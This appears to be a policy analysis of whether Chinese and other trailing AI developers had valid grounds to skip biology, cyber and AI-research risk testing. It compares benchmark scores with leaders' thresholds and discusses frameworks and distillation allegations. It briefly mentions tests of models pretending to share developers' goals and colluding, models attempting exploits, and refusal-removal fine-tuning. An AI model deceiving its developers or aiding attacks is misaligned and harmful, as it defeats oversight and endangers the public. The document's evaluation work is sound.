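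Lack of time to build tests is a reasonable explanation for the January paper. A developer that trains its model in less than two weeks has to start designing an uplift trial before it sees the final scores. Lack of time explains much less by September. The safety report used benchmark results collected in April 2025, so DeepSeek was working on safety tests within about three months of the release. Staff who could translate thousands of questions into 50 languages could also have run a public set of biology questions.

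Chinese researchers were also capable of this work. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed AI models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and automated AI research. A lack of money is an even weaker excuse for 2026. According to The Strategist, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round and promised in June to at least double every department.

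R1's weakness at hacking could justify skipping the most expensive cyber tests. It is a worse reason to skip biology tests, because R1 closed three quarters of the gap to o1 on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. That benchmark doesn't measure laboratory skill, but a high score is a good reason to run a more relevant test.

The safety report appeared with the *Nature* article, so the journal's peer-review requirements may have prompted it. Fang Liang, quoted by tech360.tv, thinks the recognition might encourage other Chinese companies that want to publish in leading journals to be more open about safety. If the journal did prompt the report, even the rise in general safety reporting may have had little to do with DeepSeek catching up in capability.

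Pressure from the Chinese government could either increase or reduce testing. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes Chinese developers' AI promises becoming more like those of Western developers. The article came out eight days after R1, so those promises can hardly have been a response to the model's success. If DeepSeek had published dangerous-capability tests later that year, an analyst couldn't have told whether the promises or the stronger model had led to them.

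Official caution may also discourage publication. According to Chang and Hsiao, it leads Chinese companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. So DeepSeek might have tested more after R1, as the capability excuse predicts, without any public sign of it.

A rough calculation shows how much secrecy weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer that catches up has a 60% chance of testing within 16 months if distance was its main reason for holding back, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. If developers always published their tests, the chance of silence would be 40% in the first case and 80% in the second. Someone starting at 50% should then lower their estimate that distance was the main reason to 33%. If only half of the developers that test publish the results, the chances of silence are 70% and 90%, and the estimate falls only to 44%. DeepSeek's silence should therefore count against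 the capability excuse, but only a little if the reports of secret tests are credible.

### Moonshot's two catch-ups

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. "Modest" seems right for Cybench, where the two models tied, but it understates the 14-point improvement on CVE-Bench. Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on agentic tasks in hacking and software engineering.

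This makes Kimi K2 Thinking a weak test of the capability excuse. Moonshot had overtaken DeepSeek but was still not very close to the leaders, so the excuse would imply only a small increase in testing. The release also attracted less attention than R1 had. In its first month on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in its first month.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, came much closer on general benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. But it was well behind in hacking in the joint British and American tests described earlier. The Decoder suggests that training on the outputs of Claude models could explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on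 Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill in its training data.

If that is right, Moonshot had a better excuse for limited cyber testing than its general score suggests. It had less excuse for weak safeguards, which TechInformed reports didn't stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. Moonshot published the weights anyway, along with a technical report. According to Forkast, the company didn't respond to questions about the government evaluation or about American allegations that it had covertly trained on Anthropic's model. The Future of Life Institute's Index leaves Moonshot out, so there are no grades from before and after K3 to compare.

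### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, less than a month after Kimi K3. Of these cases, the GLM-5.3 release is the best evidence that capability can lead a weakly tied developer to test for catastrophic risks.

The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports results on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test exploiting them.

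| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many as GLM-5.2. The two GLM models share a base model, so all of the improvement between them came from further training.

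Z.ai calls this an "emergent" capability that developed faster than it expected. That description is generous, because Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains more precisely that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to discover flaws, and that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than intended. Like mathematics in R1's case, hacking had become a subject that a model could practise with automatic grading. A developer could therefore gain this ability quickly even if leading companies blocked the use of their own models to teach it.

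Z.ai responded to the cyber results by delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners and strengthened its controls. With GLM-5, earlier that year, it had commissioned no outside testing and drawn no safety conclusion from the CyberGym score. There is no sign that Z.ai's ties to the safety community had changed much in those few months, so the stronger model is a plausible reason for the change.

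The precaution was limited, though. The model card reports no findings from the two weeks of testing and sets no threshold that would have stopped the release. The delay applied only to the weights, as DeepLearning.AI's article lists the model as already available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, so better safeguards could offer only temporary protection. Z.ai has since published the weights, and in October Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

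The card has no biology tests either. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base model. GLM-5.3 was also well ahead, in general ability, of the 2025 models that leading developers couldn't rule out would meaningfully help novices. A developer that tested whenever its model might be dangerous would have tested for biological risks too.

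One possible reason for the difference is that cyber risk was in the news. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, which gave Z.ai an example to follow, and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. Showing concern about hacking was also useful publicity for Z.ai. On the day it announced the delay, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

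If Z.ai starts testing for biological risks as its models improve, without a new law or a similar wave of publicity, that would be good evidence that capability drives its testing. If it keeps testing only for cyber risks, the two-week delay will look more like a response to the events of 2026 than a general policy of testing stronger models more carefully.

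## Were trailing models really below the risk thresholds?

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for hacking but published nothing on biology. That would be sensible if the model was close to a cyber threshold and far from a biological one. Outsiders can partly check whether it was, and whether a developer is right to call its model too weak to be worth testing, because other people have tested many of these models.

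Once a trailing model is as capable as one that a leading developer couldn't show was below the risk threshold, the trailing developer no longer has good grounds to assume that its own model is below it, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. The developer has to test the model to find out.

### When the leaders reached their thresholds

Models first neared developers' risk thresholds in biology. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was able to significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High capability in biology and chemistry. In August it did the same with GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning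 alert for its own threshold on biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI then gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, again as a precaution. Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity that September.

Under the T + L rule, a trailing developer reaches each level L months after the leader. The table uses two values for L, Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight.

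| What the leader decided | Date (T) | T + 4 months | T + 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't rule out its weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | July 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches Google DeepMind's alert | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
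| OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |

By this estimate, the excuse for skipping in-depth biology tests stopped being valid sometime between September 2025 and April 2026, and the excuse for skipping cyber tests stopped being valid between June and October 2026.

All the decisions before Astra's were precautions or early warnings, so these dates probably underestimate how long trailing models took to become dangerous. They are still reasonable for judging whether a developer should have tested. Anthropic remained unsure about Opus 4 even after in-depth tests, so a company that had run none would have had little reason to be more confident about an equally capable model, unless later research had resolved the uncertainty.

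### General scores near the biological threshold

Epoch AI's capability scores offer a rough check on the dates.

| Model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 143.4 | 140.4–150.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
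| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

An Alibaba model passed Claude Opus 4's score only two months after Opus 4 came out, sooner than even the short estimate implies. DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out six days after Opus 4 and scored about a point lower. The intervals for all these models overlap with Opus 4's, so the scores don't prove that any of them was stronger. The evidence is strongest for Kimi K2.6, whose interval overlaps with Opus 4's by only about two points.

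The choice of leading model makes a bigger difference than the intervals. Opus 4 wasn't at the frontier on this index, since o3 had scored four points higher a month earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was apparently the first open-weight model to match o3, more than nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 more than eight months after GPT-5's release. So if we use Opus 4 as the model with a biological warning, trailing developers reached its level in July 2025, but if we use GPT-5, they reached it in April 2026.

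A general score also doesn't measure skill in biology. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold, although o3 outscored Opus 4, the model that led Anthropic to add protections. Perhaps the two companies set different thresholds, or Opus 4 was better at biology than its general score suggests. A developer whose model scores 146 can conclude that it should run biology tests, but it can't predict the results from the score.

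### From DeepSeek V4 to GPT-5

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5. If the two were also equally capable in biology, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that OpenAI would have released only with extra safeguards.

How much this proves depends on what OpenAI's High rating meant. OpenAI described GPT-5 as only "on the cusp" of the High level, and applied the rating mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable.

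SecureBio's outside tests for OpenAI make the line look even less clear. The table shows average scores in percent. The human experts answered only questions chosen to suit their specialities.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (text only) | 46.0 | 44.8 | 45.8 | – |
| Human pathogens | 53.7 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| Molecular biology | 48.0 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 32.4 |
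| World-class biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | 37.4 | – |

GPT-5 averages 48.8% on the four tests and o3 averages 49.1%. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so the High threshold separated two models with nearly the same results. DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, which puts it in the range where OpenAI stopped relying on its tests to justify lighter safeguards. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's model could help someone make a weapon.

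CAISI ran no tests of V4 Pro related to biological weapons, and the model's good science scores only hint at its skill in biology. For GLM-5.2, CAISI added a set of sensitive biology questions, but it scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. A model could therefore appear unsafe on that test by giving long, wrong answers.

Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5 is enough to show that DeepSeek needed to test V4 Pro, but not that V4 Pro was dangerous. DeepSeek could have checked the comparison with little effort by running some of the public biology benchmarks that outsiders had already used on its earlier models.

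SecureBio's results count more directly against xAI, which had released Grok 4 without a report on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 averaged 46.6%, within three points of GPT-5 and o3, and had the best score in molecular biology. Within a month of Grok 4's release, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to a model with similar biology scores.

### OpenAI's comparison of open-weight models in biology

OpenAI made the most thorough outside comparison of Chinese models in biology when it was deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025. It wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, and whether that would be more dangerous than what people could already download.

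In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expertise in training models and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained it to use a web browser and to answer biology questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

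The team compared the result with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on four in-house tests:

- On obscure practical knowledge about producing biological threats, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2.
- On questions about published laboratory protocols, it was slightly better than R1-0528.
- On long written questions about creating biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three.
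- On TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that scientists wrote from their own experience, it was clearly better than all three.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss also did worse than o3 on every in-house test except one, where it scored one point higher. SecureBio's separate tests included R1-0528 but not the other two Chinese models, which were released too late. On those tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with browsing.

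According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned version was below the High risk threshold. The Chinese models did no better overall, so they were probably below it too. This is the best evidence that trailing developers had a real excuse in biology in mid-2025. METR allows this kind of argument, in which a model is compared with a stronger one that testers have cleared.

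The margin was thin, though. R1-0528 was a few points behind o3, and two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, with biology scores about the same as o3's. Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. An attacker could have trained R1-0528 the way OpenAI trained gpt-oss, and a five-point gain would have closed the gap to o3.

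OpenAI's interest in the outcome doesn't explain why the Chinese models came out slightly behind. Strong rivals made OpenAI's own release look less risky, so that interest would have led it to overrate the Chinese models.

### Knowing biology and helping in a laboratory

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported less reassuring results in July 2025. It tested 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which sorts them into green, yellow and red zones. It could not rule out that most of them were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, where a developer should strengthen safeguards and control access to the model. Controlling access is hardly possible once the developer has published the weights.

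Some of its scores, in percent, show why the verdict was so cautious.

| Model | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP-Biology) | Choosing the right fix (ProtocolQA) | Finding the error (BioLP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | 79.0 | 38.4 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 87.7 | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 83.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.3 | 76.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 83.4 | 63.0 | 18.9 |
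| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.4 | 47.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 85.1 | 45.4 | 12.0 |

The knowledge test is nearly useless for deciding which developers can be excused for testing less because their models trailed the frontier. Every model scored higher than the experts, including one with seven billion parameters, and the expert score comes from two people.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 did well on one of the two laboratory tests but not the other. On ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice, it scored within about two points of the experts. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find a serious mistake hidden in a protocol without a list of possible answers, and R1-0528 did this less than half as often as o4-mini. Someone whose experiment has failed doesn't have such a list either, so BioLP-Bench is probably the better measure of the help an attacker would need. On that measure, trailing models were still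 far behind in mid-2025.

But METR's template uses ProtocolQA. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about 20 points above the highest threshold METR's advice would allow for a developer behind the frontier, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-32B also exceeded it. Under that advice, both companies needed to run full tests from the middle of 2025. The Mistral and Llama models in the table scored well below the threshold.

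Both tests also have limits as evidence of danger. The laboratory ran them without tools such as web search, which may have lowered the scores. Neither test involved a person attempting hands-on lab work, so a model could pass both and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of it.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that runs a platform for monitoring frontier risks, reports in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that the highest level of its risk index rose in a year by 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 31% for cyberattacks. It also describes open-weight models as generally on par with proprietary ones, which could be true of typical models even while the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by months. The index appears to combine what models can do with how readily they refuse, so a rise doesn't show which of the two changed,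 or whether any model crossed a threshold.

There is less evidence for the newest models. The Shanghai laboratory left biology out when it updated its tests in February 2026. The claim that by spring 2026 trailing developers could no longer justify limited biology testing by saying their models were below the risk threshold therefore rests mostly on general capability scores, and on some of their models having been close to the threshold the year before.

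### Hacking in 2025

In cybersecurity, developers could credibly claim for longer that their trailing models were below the risk threshold. OpenAI judged both o3 and GPT-5 to be below its High threshold, so models that trailed them were very probably below it too.

The Shanghai laboratory uses a much stricter threshold. Its yellow zone for hacking starts at a "safety score" of 0.6 on Cybench, which apparently means solving 40% of the challenges. It found no model over that threshold in July 2025, but its set-up may have been too weak to show what the models could do. It reports success rates of 25% for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.5% for R1, but it seems to have swapped the two figures, since it cites them as an example of reasoning models doing better. CAISI measured 35.5% for R1-0528 on the same benchmark. With CAISI's set-up, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking later solved 40.0%, exactly at the threshold.

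GPT-5 scored 73.5% in CAISI's tests, yet OpenAI still classed it as below High under its own framework. The same Chinese model could therefore be at one organisation's warning level and far from another's threshold. Comparisons between developers are fairer if they apply OpenAI's threshold to everyone, because OpenAI used it to decide how to treat its own models.

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used a harder test, PACEbench, with 32 simulated environments. An AI agent gets five attempts at each one. The total score is

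0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D,

where A is the share of single vulnerable machines that the agent breaks into, B is its success on networks that mostly mix vulnerable and harmless machines, C covers attacks that must go through one machine to reach another, and D covers targets behind an up-to-date firewall.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 0.190, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 at 0.170 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 0.166. The laboratory had earlier suggested a yellow line equivalent to about 0.5, but for a smaller version of the test. On this evidence, no trailing developer's model was close to that line at the start of 2026.

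According to the written results, no model got past a firewall, but the table lists one success in three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and M2.1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. If the text is right, M2.1's score falls from 0.153 to under 0.09. Grok 4 scored 0.012, less than a sixth of a small ByteDance model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro scored just below GLM-4.7, although it is about nine points ahead on the ECI. Results like these probably reflect how well each model worked with the laboratory's agent software, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

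In July 2025, the Chinese government institute CAICT tested 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT didn't reveal which models got which rating, so we can't tell from the results whether any one company had an excuse for testing less. CAICT's "high risk" also isn't the same as OpenAI's High, because the tests covered the safety and security of coding models in general. Still, 11 of the 15 models were rated above low risk, and a government institute thought all three companies' models worth testing. CAICT planned another round for June and July 2026, with certificates for the companies that took part.

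### Hacking in 2026

The evidence changed in June 2026 with the release of GLM-5.2. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found it comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The two models were comparable at all four difficulty levels, from tasks for people with little security experience to tasks that usually need an expert. GLM-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5.3-Codex, as the short estimate of the lag predicts.

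GLM-5.2 was further behind on longer attacks. In AISI's simulated corporate network, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Z.ai could reasonably have argued that GLM-5.2 had the individual skills of a High model but couldn't yet combine them, but it would have needed results from long simulated attacks to support that argument.

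By July, Moonshot would have found it harder to argue that its model was too weak to be worth testing. TechInformed reports that the British and American institutes concluded Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the finding doesn't extend to well-protected companies, but this ability is still more than enough to justify testing.

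GLM-5.3's results removed most of the remaining doubt. The model lags by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, which puts it level with the best closed models from around the time of GPT-5.3-Codex or slightly later. Epoch AI's work with Firefox is stronger evidence because it involved real software. GLM-5.3's attacks worked on six releases of the browser, cost about $1,000 each, and needed only one click from the victim.

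DeepSeek had a better case than Z.ai or Moonshot for saying that its model was below the High level for cyberattacks, and in April 2026 it could fairly have said so. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model more than two months older than GPT-5.3-Codex, on AISI's short tasks. It also solved about 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with about 39% for GLM-5.2.

All these tests may understate what the trailing models can do, because AISI did no special elicitation and CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. This matters most near a threshold, where a small gain could put a model over it, so GLM-5.2 probably should have counted as a High model from its release.

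### Automated AI research

The excuse that trailing models were below the risk thresholds has held up best for automated AI research. Leading models stayed below the thresholds longer there than in other risk areas, and no trailing model could have crossed them before the leaders did. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss to test this risk because the model was so far from OpenAI's High threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5 below High for self-improvement.

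METR's measurements of autonomy support the same conclusion. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a human. In 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a model L months behind the leader can complete tasks 2^(−L/7) times as long, or about 67% as long with a four-month lag and 45% as long with an eight-month lag. A model limited to research tasks half as long is much less likely to speed up AI development.

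The Shanghai laboratory also put every model in the green zone for "uncontrolled AI R&D" in July 2025. That test measured whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, not whether it could do research, so a green rating does little to show that trailing models were below the risk thresholds.

The excuse that trailing models were below the risk thresholds began to weaken in 2026. In February, Anthropic found that it was getting harder to rule out this danger for Claude Opus 4.6. If trailing developers reached the same point after the usual four to eight months, they would have faced this difficulty between June and October.

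### Which developers could still use the excuse

Four Chinese developers reached GPT-5's general level in April 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, Alibaba's preview of Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 all had ECI scores within two points of GPT-5's. After that, none of the four could reasonably assume that its best model was below the biological threshold.

| Developer | When the excuse ran out in biology | When it ran out in cybersecurity |
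|---|---|---|
| xAI | By August 2025 (Grok 4) | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | April 2026, after a narrow margin in 2025 | After April 2026 |
| Alibaba | April 2026, after a narrow margin in 2025 | Unclear |
| Z.ai | April 2026 | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
| Moonshot | April 2026, after a narrow margin in 2025 | July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
| Mistral | Late 2026 at the earliest | Probably still holds |

These dates are for in-depth tests such as uplift trials. Giving more weight to METR's template or to Claude Opus 4's score would move the biology dates for DeepSeek and Alibaba back to mid-2025, while judging OpenAI overcautious about GPT-5 would move them later. But when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, trailing the frontier had not excused it from in-depth biology tests for about four months, so if the model was weak in biology, Z.ai needed to show that.

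Mistral is the exception. With a lag of almost 18 months, it would have reached Claude Opus 4's level around November 2026 and GPT-5's around February 2027. Both dates fall after the Future of Life Institute graded it in mid-2026, so it still had a valid reason to skip expensive biology tests.

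## What trailing developers learn from the leaders

Mistral wouldn't have to invent biology tests if it decided to run them after all. Leading developers and safety researchers have published lists of dangers, sets of test questions, model policies and long reports of results, and any trailing developer can use them. A trailing developer's actions are therefore partly a reaction to what others have found, and don't show what it would do if nobody had gone first.

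### Why leaders meet dangers first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why news of a danger usually reaches trailing developers before the capability does. They start with the falling cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which was more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and algorithms needed less computing power.

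In their model, a developer that spends i dollars on computing power gets a model with performance

p = f(i),

where f improves over time. This has two effects. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the "performance effect"). When some dangerous ability first becomes possible, only the biggest spenders can afford a model that has it. Companies with moderate budgets get there later, and individuals later still. By then the leaders may have run into another danger.

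The paper's curves are only conceptual, but some figures it cites allow a rough estimate of the wait. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and image-recognition algorithms needed half as much of it every nine months. Together these trends halve the cost of a given ability about every six and a half months. If the cost halves every h months, a trailing developer has to wait about

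h × log₂(leader's budget ÷ its own budget)

months. With half of the leader's budget it waits six and a half months, and with a tenth it waits about 22. Language models may well improve at a different rate. The formula also assumes that every developer learns of better methods at once, whereas Pilz and colleagues note that leaders increasingly keep theirs secret.

The term "critical period" has been used for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. During this period, governments can tighten checks on DNA orders, and defenders can use the strongest models to repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. These measures work only if the leaders test their models thoroughly and share what they find. If a leader publishes its model's weights, the critical period ends immediately.

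A leader's published risk findings also warn trailing developers. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI rated o1-preview as medium risk because the model could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats, according to METR. So DeepSeek had a public reason to check R1's biology skills before releasing it four months later, but it published no such check.

### Borrowed thresholds and frameworks

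Trailing developers can most easily borrow the leaders' list of dangers. Amazon's framework covers the same three dangers as Anthropic's. Developers' thresholds are also similar. Judging by the excerpts that METR sets side by side, the biological weapons thresholds of OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 concern much the same kind of user as Anthropic's.

Anthropic published its policy first, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the others copied it. They may have consulted the same experts or read the same research. Some companies also adopted the form of a framework without most of the content. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but contains little about catastrophes. Counting every framework as borrowed catastrophic-risk practice would exaggerate how far that practice had spread.

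The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's framework is more like the Western ones. It tests for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, automated AI research, self-replication, manipulation, deception by the model, and collusion between models. Versions of the first six appear in the Western policies that METR surveyed. The laboratory's yellow and red zones also work much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and critical levels. Collusion isn't on METR's list, so the laboratory didn't just copy its framework from others.

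Chinese companies have therefore had a domestic template since July 2025, but having one evidently makes little difference to a company that doesn't want a policy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in mid-2026. Elsewhere, 20 companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but METR found only 12 published policies.

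### Public test sets

xAI shows how far a developer can get with other people's tests. Its model cards report scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge; on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks for help with laboratory problems; and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Even with little sign of a safety team, the company could publish figures on biology and hacking for little more than the cost of running the questions.

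How much this distorts a comparison depends on who wrote the tests. The Center for AI Safety helped create WMDP and worked with SecureBio on the virology test, so without the safety community xAI might have had nothing similar to run. Researchers at Stanford University led the work on Cybench, which uses challenges from existing hacking competitions, and something like it would probably exist without that community.

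xAI's ties complicate the picture as well. When the company launched in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Its use of the center's tests may be partly the result of that link, in which case the tests aren't purely something xAI picked up from outside. A simple division into strongly and weakly tied developers hides this.

A trailing developer can even borrow the format for its results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a three-page template for reporting chemical and biological tests, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and leading AI companies. Developers who use it explain, among other things, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Z.ai published GLM-5's CyberGym score without that kind of explanation.

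### Leaders' results as a reason to skip a test

A trailing developer can also infer that its own model is harmless from reports that a stronger one is. METR's template, G42's framework and the EU Code all allow versions of this argument, under the conditions described earlier.

It is much harder to find out how often developers do this without a written rule. Companies seldom explain why they skip a test, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company skipped it because a leader had already checked or because it didn't care.

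The argument also depends on a result showing that the stronger model lacks a dangerous ability, and leaders' reports often don't provide one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that readers may be unable to tell whether a model scored badly because it lacked the ability, because the testers didn't draw it out, or because the model refused to answer. Some developers report results only for models with their safeguards switched on. Suppose a leader's model answers 20% of a set of dangerous questions correctly because it refuses most of them. A trailing developer's model that is a little weaker but refuses nothing might score 60%. If the trailing developer took the leader's 20% as an upper limit for its own model, it would skip a test it needed to run.

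### Training on leaders' outputs

Knowledge can also pass directly from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation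 campaign against Claude* (2026).

By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers. The table gives its counts for five of them, with daily averages to adjust for the different lengths of time the report covered.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
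| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but its daily average is less than a third as high. Anthropic may have observed DeepSeek during two unusually busy weeks. The counts are also a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, so some of these exchanges may not have become training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also cautions that the figures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

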